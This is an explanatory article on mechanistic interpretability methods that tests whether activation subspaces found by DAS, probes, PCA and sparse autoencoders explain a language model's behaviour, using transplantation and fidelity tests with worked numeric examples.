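# Testing whether a low-dimensional subspace of activations explains a model's behaviour

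## What it means for a subspace to explain an effect

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine and change the numbers a neural network computes to learn how it arrives at its outputs. Much of their evidence comes from interventions, in which they alter part of the network's internal state during a run and measure what happens to the output. In language models, a very small alteration is often enough to change the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, describes a well-known case in which adding a multiple of one vector to a model's internal state steers the model towards refusing a request, and subtracting that multiple steers it away from refusal.

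Barez and colleagues are careful not to say that the vector explains refusal. Other structures inside the model may also affect refusal, and changing refusal by pushing activations along the direction does not show that the direction captures all of it. At this point the researcher has a recovered effect, a change in the output that an intervention on the internal state has reproduced. Saying that those few directions explain the effect is a further claim, and "explain" can mean several things, so an experiment can support the claim in one sense but not in another.

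### Hidden states, directions and subspaces

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them in a stack of layers. At each layer and each token position it computes a vector of n numbers, the hidden state; researchers also call these numbers activations. The width n is 768 in the older model BERT-base and 896 in the small recent model Qwen2.5-0.5B. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, the usual object of study is the residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds:

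new state = old state + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from other token positions. The MLP, a small network inside the layer, transforms each position on its own. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) describes the stream as a bottleneck, meaning that whatever in the input affects the output has to be present at some token position in every layer. It therefore makes sense to look for an explanation in the stream.

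Looking at the n numbers one at a time rarely works, because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. Nothing in the residual stream's arithmetic singles out the individual axes either, so a concept may just as well lie along a combination of them. Researchers therefore work with directions. A direction is a vector d of length 1, and the projection dᵀh (multiply matching entries, then add) measures how much of the state h lies along it. This practice assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models store concepts as directions. Barez and colleagues report good support for a weak form of the hypothesis, in which some concepts are stored this way, and a growing list of counterexamples to the strong form, in which all of them are. A candidate subspace can therefore fail its tests because no flat subspace represents the concept.

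A subspace of rank k is spanned by k mutually perpendicular unit vectors, which form the columns of a matrix P. For a state h, Pᵀh gives its k coordinates inside the subspace, PPᵀh is the part of h that lies in the subspace, and h − PPᵀh is the rest.

### Moving a subspace's content from one run to another

A test needs two inputs that differ in the thing of interest and in little else. CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 mostly grammatical tasks, generates such pairs from templates. One pair consists of "The author near the senators", which calls for "is", and "The authors near the senators", which calls for "are". Let the singular sentence be the base run, the one on which the researcher intervenes, and the plural sentence the source run, which supplies the activations. At a given layer and token position the two runs have states h_b and h_s. Transplantation replaces h_b by

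h_b + PPᵀ(h_s − h_b)

and lets the rest of the network run on from there. The formula takes the difference between the two states, keeps only the part that lies in the subspace, and adds that part to the base state. Inside the subspace the result matches the source run, and outside it the result matches the base run. If P has all n columns, PPᵀ changes nothing and the formula returns h_s itself. This is the whole-state transplant. It involves no learned choice of directions, which is why Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, take it as their reference for every method that does involve one.

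We also need a number to measure the output. The model gives every possible next token a score, called its logit. We use the difference z = logit("are") − logit("is"), which is the log odds of "are" over "is", or the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The total effect is the change in z when the source sentence entirely replaces the base sentence. Arora and colleagues score an intervention by a log odds-ratio, which equals the change in z that the intervention causes.

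A common alternative is interchange intervention accuracy, the fraction of pairs on which the model gives the intended answer after the transplant. It is coarser than the change in log odds. Suppose the base run gives "is" a probability of 60% and "are" 15%, and a transplant changes these to 45% and 40%. The log odds have moved by about 1.3, but the pair still counts as a failure because "is" remains more likely than "are".

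### Four questions about a state of three numbers

In a small example, the hidden state has three numbers. The base state is (1, 0, 2), the source state is (3, 1, 0), and the candidate subspace has rank 1, with direction (1, 0, 0). The target output has weights (1, 1, 0) on the state, so it is the sum of the first two numbers. An unrelated output has weights (0, 0, 1), so it equals the third.

| Operation | State | Target | Unrelated |
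|---|---|---|---|
| Base run | (1, 0, 2) | 1 | 2 |
| Source run | (3, 1, 0) | 4 | 0 |
| Transplant the direction into the base run | (3, 0, 2) | 3 | 2 |
| Transplant the whole state into the base run | (3, 1, 0) | 4 | 0 |
| Revert the direction in the source run | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| Keep only the direction in the source run | (3, 0, 0) | 3 | 0 |

The total effect is 4 − 1 = 3. The transplantation question is whether the subspace carries the behaviour from one input to the other. It mostly does, since copying the first number across moves the target by 2 of the 3. The remaining 1 comes from the second number, which the candidate subspace leaves out.

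An intervention is local if it leaves unchanged everything it was not meant to affect. The same subspace transplant leaves the unrelated output at 2, whereas the whole-state transplant moves the target by the full 3 but also changes the unrelated output to 0. The whole state looks like the better explanation if we measure only the target, even though transplanting it does not isolate the part of the state responsible for the effect.

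To test necessity, the researcher starts from the source run and removes the subspace's contribution. Changing the first number from 3 back to its base value of 1 lowers the target from 4 to 2, which removes 2 of the total effect of 3.

Fidelity is the degree to which the output is preserved when only the subspace's content is kept. If everything outside the subspace is set to zero, the source run's target is 3 instead of 4. The base run becomes (1, 0, 0) and its target stays at 1, so fidelity can differ between inputs. Fidelity also depends on the values that replace the removed content. If they come from the average of the two states, (2, 0.5, 1), instead of being zeros, the source run's target is 3.5.

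Transplantation and removal give the same number here, 2, because the outputs are weighted sums of the state. With weights w, the transplant changes the target by wᵀPPᵀ(h_s − h_b), and reverting the subspace in the source run subtracts the same amount. A real network has further nonlinear layers between the state and the output, so the two results can differ. Suppose the output is the larger of two numbers, with base state (0, 0) and source state (1, 1). Transplanting the first number raises the output from 0 to 1, which is the total effect, but reverting that number in the source run leaves the output at 1 because the second number is still 1. If the output is instead the smaller of the two numbers, the transplant leaves it at 0, while the reversal lowers it from 1 to 0 and so removes the total effect.

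Neither case is unusual. Barez and colleagues note that strict necessity and sufficiency are hard to establish in practice, since many behaviours, much like the "larger of two" output, depend on redundant pathways. Another source of disagreement is that a transplant combines two runs into a state that neither produced, such as (3, 0, 2) above. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show that states outside the model's natural range can activate pathways that ordinary inputs do not.

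### How researchers build candidates

The example specified the direction (1, 0, 0), but in practice researchers have to find candidate subspaces. Their methods differ mainly in what information they use.

The simplest way to choose d is to take a difference of class means. The inputs are sorted into two classes, such as singular and plural subjects, and the hidden states are averaged within each class, so that d points along μ₁ − μ₂. With only one example per class, as in the three-number case, d points along h_s − h_b, and transplanting along it is the same as transplanting the whole state, including its effect on unrelated output. Averaging over many pairs cancels the differences that are unrelated to the class.

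A linear probe predicts the class from a weighted sum of the hidden state's components, a·h + b, and its weight vector a serves as the direction. Linear discriminant analysis multiplies the difference between the class means by the inverse of the within-class covariance, Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂), which gives less weight to directions along which states vary a lot within each class.

Principal component analysis (PCA) does not use the classes. It finds the direction along which the states vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on up to the desired rank. The largest variation may be unrelated to the behaviour in question. In *MIB*, a benchmark of interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) therefore learn an on-or-off mask that selects the components relevant to the task.

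Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also start without labels. An SAE is a second network that rebuilds hidden states from a few entries of a large dictionary. In the notation of *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the encoder computes feature activations f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), where σ sets most entries to zero, and the decoder rebuilds x as a weighted sum of the columns of W_dec, with the entries of f as weights. There are far more columns than dimensions. Each column is a direction, and a candidate subspace consists of one or several of them. Training minimises

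‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

where x̂ is the rebuilt state and the second term penalises the total size of the activations. One detail shows how easily such an objective goes astray. Unless the columns have a fixed length, Barez and colleagues explain, training can shrink the activations and lengthen the columns to match, which lowers the penalty without making anything sparser. An earlier design, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), uses one matrix for both halves, with the encoder as the decoder's transpose. SAE columns are generally not perpendicular to one another, so they do not fit the formula with P directly; Mueller and colleagues exchange the feature activations between the two runs instead.

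The output gradient is the direction in the hidden state along which z rises fastest. It is computed from the output, without labels. In the three-number example, it is (1, 1, 0) scaled to length 1. It does better than the original candidate because transplanting along this direction alone moves the target by the full 3 and leaves the unrelated output at 2. But the resulting state is (2.5, 1.5, 2), and its second number is higher than in either the base run (0) or the source run (1). A transplantation can therefore score perfectly while producing a state the model never reached by itself.

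Finally, a random direction gives a low baseline for comparison. When the output is a weighted sum of the state, transplanting along a random direction produces, on average, the total effect divided by n, the number of dimensions in the state. That is a third of the total effect in three dimensions and about a thousandth in a real model.

Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that all these recipes choose P without running the intervention. In their view, the usual division into supervised and unsupervised methods hides this, because it groups the linear probe with a method that runs the intervention thousands of times, adjusting the subspace until the transplant works.

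### Distributed alignment search

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced that method, distributed alignment search (DAS), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. It begins with the hypothesis that the network implements some small algorithm. Mueller and colleagues give an example from two-digit addition, where the hypothesis is that the model carries the one. The base input is 17 + 25, which involves a carry, and the source input is 30 + 47, which does not. If the algorithm runs on the base input but takes its carry from the source, it returns 32 instead of 42. This is the counterfactual label, the answer the network should give on the base input when the subspace that holds the carry is replaced with its value from the source run. Because 32 is not the correct answer to either input, the network is unlikely to produce it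 by accident.

DAS then looks for the subspace:

1. Choose pairs of base and source inputs, and compute each pair's counterfactual label with the algorithm.
2. Run both inputs and multiply both hidden states by an orthogonal matrix R. This rotates the coordinate system and loses nothing.
3. Swap: overwrite the first k rotated coordinates of the base state with those of the source state.
4. Rotate back and let the network finish its run.
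5. Compare the output with the counterfactual label, by cross-entropy (the negative log probability the network gives that label).
6. Update R by gradient descent to reduce this loss, with the network's own weights frozen, and repeat.

Rotating and swapping is equivalent to applying the transplant formula with the first k rows of R as the directions in P. CausalGym uses a one-dimensional version in which the label is the source sentence's next word. It trains each direction on 400 examples and tests it on 100 others.

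A toy network from Geiger and colleagues shows why the rotation matters. The network computes "p and q" from two inputs that are each 0 or 1. Its hidden layer rotates the input by 20°, and the output is the sum of the two hidden numbers minus 1.8, with a positive result meaning True. Suppose the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). If the first hidden number stood for p, copying it from the source to the base should make the answer True. Instead, the output is about 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which is False. Rotating the hidden states back by 20° before the swap makes the first coordinate exactly p, and copying that coordinate gives +0.08, which is True. The network therefore implements the algorithm, but its individual neurons don't represent the algorithm's variables.

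On a larger network, trained to decide whether two pairs of objects stand in the same relation (both equal or both unequal), DAS found subspaces for the two equality relations with interchange accuracy of up to 100%, compared with 60% for the best search over groups of neurons. Geiger and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and found a subspace with perfect interchange accuracy for whether one word entails another. When they searched inside that subspace, it split almost perfectly into separate representations of the two words, so it held the information needed to compute the relation rather than the relation itself. Perfect interchange accuracy therefore doesn't establish what a subspace represents. They also tested DAS on a network with random weights that performed at chance. DAS failed when the hidden layer was small, but interchange accuracy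 rose as the layer grew to many times the width of the input. A search through enough dimensions will find some directions that steer the output, even if the network has learned nothing.

In DAS, the researcher chooses the rank k. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) removes the manual search over k with a variant called Boundless DAS, which learns the rotation together with a mask of values between 0 and 1 over the rotated coordinates. Both versions optimise the same quantity that a transplantation test uses to score them, and DAS directions often move the output further than transplanting the whole state does.

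### Why decoding a concept does not show that the model uses it

Before interventions became routine, researchers usually showed that a subspace mattered by training a probe to read the concept from it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of that literature, attributes the weakness of this evidence to how probing works. The probe is trained on the hidden states of an already trained model, without reference to the model's original task. A good score establishes a correlation between the states and the concept, but it doesn't show whether later layers use the information.

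The third number in the three-number example is such a case. It is 2 in the base run and 0 in the source run, so a probe on that number alone tells the two runs apart without error. But it has zero weight in the target output, so transplanting it does not change the target.

A label can be decodable from a model's activations without changing its prediction, even at the last step before the answer. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a small example in which the correct label Z is 0 or 1, the final hidden state equals Z, and the model's scores for the two answers are 0 and Z − 2. The second score is always negative, so the model always predicts class zero, even though the label can be read from that score alone.

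In trained networks, too, a probe can decode a property that the model makes little use of. Belinkov reviews work by Elazar and colleagues, who trained linear probes for grammatical properties, projected the probes' directions out of the hidden state and repeated this until little of the property was left. Removing an easily decoded property did not necessarily hurt the model's performance much. Probes can even extract a good deal of information from networks with random weights. But when Giulianelli and colleagues used gradients from a probe for subject–verb agreement to adjust a language model's states, the model did better on sentences designed to test agreement. Probes therefore sometimes find information the model uses, but a probe's accuracy is not enough to identify those cases.

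*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) reports a cleaner experiment on two-layer transformers trained to close nested brackets, a task whose relevant variables are known exactly. Nesting depth and the distance to the matching bracket could both be decoded from the residual stream. Removing the depth subspace did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task, and removing a low-rank distance subspace reduced accuracy very little, less than removing a random subspace of equal rank did. Blocking a single attention link, from the closing bracket to its partner, lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for a randomly chosen link. However, further interventions suggest that the depth and distance information does help to set up that attention link, so a finding that a subspace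 is unused applies only to the place in the network and the method of removal that were tested.

Larger or messier settings give similar results. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) studies recurrent networks that solve Sudoku and maze puzzles, and finds many task variables that can be linearly decoded but whose removal does about as much damage as random controls. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) finds that a concept's parent in a hierarchy can be decoded in all four models it studies, but in one of them, Qwen3 14B, editing the corresponding directions often has only a weak effect on the model's word predictions.

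*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) finds mismatches in both directions between what a probe can decode and what affects the answer, using image models that count objects. In the final layer, a probe can read the count from the states at the objects' positions, but swapping those states no longer affects the answer. In the middle layers, swapping the states flips the answer even though a probe recovers little about the count. A researcher who used probe accuracy to choose where to intervene would have missed the middle layers. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend using probes to generate hypotheses and then testing those hypotheses causally. CausalGym does this by using the probe's weight vector as one more candidate direction in the transplant formula.

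## Fidelity tests: keeping only the subspace

A probe can score well on information that the model ignores. In a fidelity test, the researcher makes the model finish its run with the candidate subspace's content alone and compares the output with the original. The state h becomes

PPᵀh + (r − PPᵀr)

where r is a reference state that supplies everything outside the subspace. It can be zero, the average state over many inputs, or the state from one other input. In the last case this is the transplant formula again, with h as the source and r as the base. For a sparse autoencoder, the researcher replaces the state with the SAE's reconstruction of it, so the test discards whatever the SAE failed to rebuild.

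### Scoring the output

The broadest measure is the model's average next-token cross-entropy loss on ordinary text. Another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p(t) log(p(t)/q(t)), where p is the original model's distribution over next tokens and q is the distribution after the intervention. KL divergence detects changes in the distribution that can leave the average loss the same. Suppose the original model gives tokens A and B probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the intervention reverses them. If A and B are each the next token half the time, the average loss is unchanged, but the divergence is 0.08. For a narrow task with two competing answers, researchers usually measure the difference between the answers' logits.

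None of these numbers means much without a scale, so it is common to report a ratio:

f = (m(kept) − m(nothing kept)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing kept))

Here m is the chosen measure, and "nothing kept" means that the reference replaces the entire state. The ratio is 0 when the kept part recovers nothing and 1 when it matches the full model. Mueller and colleagues use it, with the logit difference as m, to score circuits, which are sets of model components rather than subspaces. With the loss as m and zero as the reference, it is the "loss recovered" score that *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, lists among the standard metrics. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) writes the same quantity as one minus the remaining fraction of the loss increase caused by zeroing the state.

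The ratio can also go above 1. If the target output is the first number of the state minus the second, the state (3, 1, 0) gives 2, and keeping only the first number gives 3. With a zero reference, f is 1.5. A researcher looking for the parts that help the model do a task may welcome this, but as a description of the model's behaviour it is 50% too high. Mueller and colleagues therefore compute f at many circuit sizes and report two areas, one under the curve of f and one between the curve and 1. If a method scores 0.8 at one size and 1.2 at another, the scores average to a perfect 1 in the first area, but the second area includes an error of 0.2 at each size. The same could be done for a subspace by varying its rank.

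### The reference value changes the score

The earlier example had a source state of (3, 1, 0), a base state of (1, 0, 2) and a target output equal to the sum of the first two numbers. Keeping only the first number of the source state gives these scores:

| Reference | Nothing kept | First number kept | Full model | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero: (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |
| Mean of the two states: (2, 0.5, 1) | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4 | 0.67 |
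| The base state: (1, 0, 2) | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.67 |

For an output that is a weighted sum, f is the share of wᵀ(h − r) that comes from inside the subspace. With a zero reference, f therefore measures the subspace's share of the whole state's contribution to the output, including whatever is the same for every input. With the other two references, f measures only its share of the contribution from what differs between inputs. These two references give the same score here because the mean lies halfway between the two states, but they usually give different scores in a nonlinear network.

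*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows how much the choice of replacement can matter, using a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. At each position, the transformer computes the proportion of earlier characters that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Replacing what that connection carries with the values from another input changes nothing, so by this test the connection is not part of the explanation. Replacing it with zeros destroys the position information, so the connection now counts as part of the explanation. Which answer is correct depends on whether the task includes working out the positions.

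The same paper re-examines a well-known GPT-2 circuit for indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence such as "When Anna and Tom met, Tom gave a ball to" with "Anna". Wang and colleagues, who found the circuit, reported that it recovered 87% of the model's logit difference when they replaced everything else with mean values. Miller and colleagues got systematically lower scores when they used values from other inputs instead of means. When they replaced individual connections instead of whole components, the median rose well above 100%. Averaging the ratio over prompts also gave a substantially higher score than taking the ratio of the averages. For some prompts the score reached tens of thousands of percent, which happens when the ratio's denominator is close to zero, so an average near 100% can hide large errors in both directions.

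Some results are less fragile. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, repeated their circuit experiments with means in place of zeros and reached the same conclusions. But zero is a questionable reference in the residual stream, because zeroing the stream removes nearly everything the model has computed. The loss then becomes so large that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Suppose the full model has a loss of 3, zeroing raises it to 13, and a reconstruction gives 3.2. The reconstruction has recovered 98% of the loss, although an increase of 0.2 is large for a language model.

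In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) report that their 16-million-feature SAE, trained on GPT-4, scores 98.2% against a zero reference. But using its reconstructions raises GPT-4's loss to what they would expect from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. They propose reporting this compute figure instead of the score because it doesn't depend on how badly the model fails when its state is zeroed.

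### Variance explained and behaviour preserved

Papers often report the fraction of activation variance a subspace explains, which is easier to compute than fidelity because it doesn't require running the model again. But explained variance measures reconstruction, and it can differ from fidelity by any amount. Suppose the state consists of two uncorrelated numbers, one with a variance of 99 and no effect on the output, and the other with a variance of 1 that determines the output. PCA at rank 1 then explains 99% of the variance and has a fidelity of zero.

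In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) found a large gap of this kind in GPT-2, whose states have 768 dimensions. Salfati measured it using perplexity (the exponential of the loss), which was 47 for the unmodified model.

| Principal components kept | Variance explained | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| All 768 | 100% | 47 |

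Salfati explains this by defining a direction's importance as its variance times the output's sensitivity to it, and reports that sensitivity is roughly uniform across directions. That cannot be the whole explanation, because if sensitivity were uniform, importance would be as concentrated as variance, and eight components should have been nearly enough.

A more likely cause is that a few outlier tokens produce most of the variance. Delisle and Tan (2026, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*) studied ten language models in which a few tokens have extremely large values in a few dimensions. In the models' middle layers, these outliers put between 70% and 99.9% of the variance along the first principal component. In GPT-2 the share is about 97%, although only about 1.4% of tokens have such large states. A projection can therefore keep 95% of the variance and still lose most of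 what distinguishes one ordinary token from another.

SAE scores have the same problem. If the first component accounts for a share w₁ of the variance and the SAE rebuilds it almost perfectly, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is about 1/(1 − w₁) times the unexplained share of the total. For Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan's SAEs explain 99.96% of the total variance but miss 33% of the variance outside the first component, almost 900 times the share they miss overall.

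They therefore compare SAEs with PCA on the variance outside that component, allowing each method 64 coefficients per token. Fixed PCA always uses the next 64 principal components. For each token, adaptive PCA picks the 64 components with the largest coefficients. The SAE activates up to 64 features out of a dictionary of 16,384. On Llama-3.1-8B, fixed PCA leaves 0.69 of this variance unexplained, adaptive PCA leaves 0.59, and the SAE leaves 0.25. The three methods rank in the same order in the eight other models they compared.

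This is good evidence that SAEs reconstruct activations more efficiently, but it does not show which method best preserves behaviour. Delisle and Tan measured how much the loss rises when SAE reconstructions replace the activations, but not when PCA reconstructions do. We also cannot infer the rise in loss from the unexplained variance. The SAE for Pythia-70M leaves 11% of the variance outside the first component unexplained and raises the loss by 0.176, while the one for Llama-3.1-8B leaves 26% unexplained and raises the loss by only 0.089. This comparison is loose because the models differ, but the mismatch also appears within a single model. When Delisle and Tan trained an SAE for Pythia-1.4B with the first component handled separately, reconstruction error fell by 1.6% and the rise in loss shrank by 10.4%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the reductions were 4.9% and 3.2%.

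Reconstruction error is still informative within one family of SAEs. Gao and colleagues found that it follows a clean power law with both KL divergence and the increase in loss when they vary only the size of the dictionary. The relationship may not hold when they change the number of active features after training. The SAE's 0.25 is also not the score of any single low-dimensional subspace, because an SAE uses a new set of directions for every token, whereas fixed PCA uses one subspace of rank 64 for all of them.

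A subspace can also capture a good deal of variation without being specific to the concept the researcher has in mind. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) takes the difference v between a model's states for the same problem in two languages and computes ‖Uᵀv‖²/‖v‖², the share of v's squared length that lies in a subspace with perpendicular unit directions U. On a multilingual mathematics benchmark, rank-10 subspaces built from language labels captured between 24% and 46% of the squared length at the layers where capture was lowest. Ordinary PCA on the activations, which uses no labels, also captured a substantial part of the difference.

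### Choosing directions by their relevance to the output

PCA ignores how the network responds to the directions it finds. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, corrected this for image classifiers with a method they called principal relevant component analysis (PRCA). Each image has an activation vector a and a second vector c, which describes how the output responds to small changes in a. They define the relevance of a subspace with directions U as

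R = (Uᵀa)ᵀ(Uᵀc)

A direction scores highly only if the activations are large along it and raise the output. The leading eigenvectors of the average of acᵀ + caᵀ span the subspace with the highest average relevance. For a single image, this gives the direction halfway between a and c. If c equals a, the method reduces to PCA without mean subtraction.

To test a subspace, they traced its relevance back to patches of the image, removed the patches from most to least relevant and recorded how quickly the classifier's score fell. Lower values mean a faster fall. With one dimension on VGG16, a standard image network, the value was 5.36 for PRCA, 7.67 for the single most relevant feature map, 7.92 for PCA and 9.28 for a random direction. PRCA had the lowest value among the subspaces in all six combinations of model and attribution method, though in one of them its lead over PCA was well within the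 error bars. On a newer network, NFNet, PCA did worse than a random direction (6.64 against 5.46).

On VGG16, PRCA's single dimension even beat the full activation vector, which scored 5.97. Chormai and colleagues attribute this to removing signals that count against the class and obscure mildly relevant parts of the image. However, their experiment is not a fidelity test in the sense used here, because the classifier never runs on the projected state. It shows that the subspace picks out the pixels that matter, but not whether the model would still produce the same output without the rest of the state.

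### Sparse autoencoders against supervised features

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, ran GPT-2 Small on reconstructed activations for the indirect object task. To set a standard for a good score, they built features from labels. They described each prompt by three attributes: the name that appears twice, the name that appears once, and which of them comes first. The feature for an attribute value is the average activation over prompts with that value, minus the overall average. The reconstruction â of an activation a is the overall average plus the features for the prompt's three attribute values.

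Their sufficiency test replaces a with â at the locations in the known circuit and measures how much of the logit difference survives. Their necessity test removes the reconstruction instead, replacing a with the mean plus the reconstruction error, a − â. If the error still contains the information the task requires, the model will keep working. They compare the damage with that from replacing a with the mean alone. In the three-number example, the reconstruction (3, 0.5, 1) leaves an error of (0, 0.5, −1). Adding this error to the mean gives (2, 1, 0), which lowers the target from 4 to 3. The mean alone lowers it to 2.5, so deleting the reconstruction does two-thirds as much damage as using the mean alone.

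The supervised features did well on both tests. SAEs trained on prompts from the task did significantly worse, though not disastrously, and SAEs trained on general web text did worse still. This ranking comes from one task in one small model, and Makelov and colleagues did not tune their SAEs exhaustively. But the supervised features show that a small set of features can preserve this behaviour, so the task does not explain the SAEs' lower scores. Makelov and colleagues also note that the tests evaluate a dictionary as a whole and do not show whether it separates the concepts inside the activations. They treat a poor score as a sign of fundamental failure and a good one as only a first step. *SAEBench* similarly calls reconstruction scores "necessary but not sufficient".

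### How a subspace can pass without explaining the behaviour

A large enough subspace always passes. At full rank the projection returns h unchanged, and for an output that is a weighted sum of the state, a random subspace of rank k has an average f of k/n. In a model with 768 dimensions, 384 random directions would recover half of the effect on average. A fidelity score therefore has to come with the rank, and preferably with a curve showing how the score changes as the rank grows. SAEs have a similar problem. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could give every state its own feature and rebuild it perfectly with one active entry, without revealing any structure. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that even at ordinary sizes, SAEs with frozen random parts do only modestly worse on loss and KL divergence than fully trained ones.

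A small subspace can also pass because the test inputs are too uniform. Suppose the state has two numbers, the output is the first one, and the two are equal on every test input. Projecting onto the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 replaces both numbers with their average. This leaves a state such as (2, 2) unchanged, so fidelity is perfect, even though the direction gives equal weight to the second number, which the output does not use. On a new input with state (2, 0), the projection gives (1, 1), and the output is 1 instead of 2.

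Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) observed such failures in trained networks in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained two-layer transformers to close brackets of 20 types, nested up to 10 deep. They then simplified the second layer's keys and queries, the vectors whose match determines where attention goes, by projecting them onto their leading singular vectors (found much as in PCA). With four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from the training data. On new patterns, the original still got almost everything right, but the simplified model's predictions differed considerably from the original's. With eight dimensions, the simplified model also failed at depths of 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded.

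The errors suggest that the leading dimensions captured coarse properties, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, and that the projection removed finer distinctions. The coarse properties are often enough to find the right partner in familiar sequences, but deeper or unfamiliar sequences need the finer distinctions.

The gap also appeared in models trained to predict the next character of Java code. The simplified and original models' predictions agreed less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The worst case was an attention head involved in repeating earlier words. Simplifying it reduced agreement on such words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. The gap did not appear on more deeply nested Java code, so changing the inputs does not always reveal the problem. The models were small, and Friedman and colleagues simplified one component at a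 time.

Fitting the projection on more varied inputs might close some of these gaps. But a feature that matters for generalisation may account for little of the variance, because it is rare in the training data or hard to compute. A method that ranks directions by variance can then drop the feature even when the data include it.

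## Transplantation tests, with the whole state as reference

In published results, transplanting a subspace often moves the output further towards the source's answer than transplanting the whole state, even though the subspace is only part of that state. On the CausalGym benchmark, a single DAS direction scores a median of two to three times as much as the whole-state transplant. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) reports a DAS direction that recovers 109.8% of the output difference between a positive and a negative movie review, while copying the whole layer recovers exactly 100%.

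Transplanting part of the state can have a larger effect than transplanting the whole state. The rest of the state may work against the answer, in which case the part could carry the concept better than the whole. But the training may also have found a way of pushing the output that the network doesn't use on these inputs, so a larger effect isn't necessarily stronger evidence, although researchers usually count it as such. Tanyel and Ayvaz worked out when a part can have a larger effect than the whole, and how much of the excess comes from the training objective.

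### Accuracy can hide an excess

The effect size of a transplant is the change it causes in the log odds z, whereas interchange accuracy is only the fraction of pairs on which the model gives the intended answer. When only two answers compete, the intended answer wins if z ends up above zero. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) interprets high accuracy in the usual way, as meaning that the network faithfully implements the hypothesised algorithm.

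Accuracy depends only on the sign of z. Suppose z is −2 in the base run and 3 in the source run, so the total effect is 5. Transplanting the whole state just before the output brings z to 3. Transplanting along a learned direction with an effect of 12 brings z to 10. Both transplants count as successes, so accuracy doesn't reflect the excess effect of 7. An excess raises accuracy only if the whole-state transplant still gets some pairs wrong.

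Tanyel and Ayvaz found 1,103 cases (each one task in one model) in which DAS moved the output by more than the total effect. In 555 of them, DAS was also significantly more accurate than the whole-state transplant. In another 317, both transplants got every test pair right, so a benchmark that scores accuracy, as RAVEL and MIB mostly do, could not have detected the excess.

Methods can also rank differently on the two measures. Tigges and colleagues report both for Pythia-1.4b, a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. They give the effect as a percentage of the output difference between the two original reviews, and the accuracy as the percentage of pairs whose predicted sentiment flips.

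| Direction | Effect, template reviews | Flips, template reviews | Effect, real reviews | Flips, real reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 109.8% | 100.0% | 47.0% | 53.5% |
| Mean difference | 73.9% | 81.8% | 27.5% | 17.4% |
| Linear probe | 71.1% | 86.4% | 30.8% | 16.8% |
| k-means (difference between two cluster centres) | 67.2% | 72.7% | 22.1% | 14.8% |
| First principal component | 62.7% | 72.7% | 17.8% | 12.3% |
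| Random | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

On the template reviews, the mean difference has a larger effect than the probe but flips fewer answers. On real reviews, DAS has 1.7 times the effect of the mean difference but flips three times as many answers, because an answer flips only when the effect passes a threshold.

High accuracy is also weaker evidence when the method is flexible. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be mapped onto any algorithm if the map may be arbitrarily complex. Restricting the map to a rotation, as DAS does, avoids that result. But the paper also reports linear maps whose interchange accuracy was higher than the network's own accuracy on the task.

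### What the whole-state transplant measures

Transplanting the whole state at a site measures how far the network itself would have moved the output. We call this effect G and use it as the reference for judging whether the effect of any learned direction at that site is too large. The excess is the learned effect minus G.

G equals the total effect T at two kinds of site. The first is all token positions in a layer, provided that the two inputs have the same length. The second is the final layer's state at the last position. In both cases, the rest of the network computes its output from the transplanted states alone, so the output is the same as in the source run. If a transplant at either kind of site has an effect larger than T, it cannot be reproducing what the network does on the source input.

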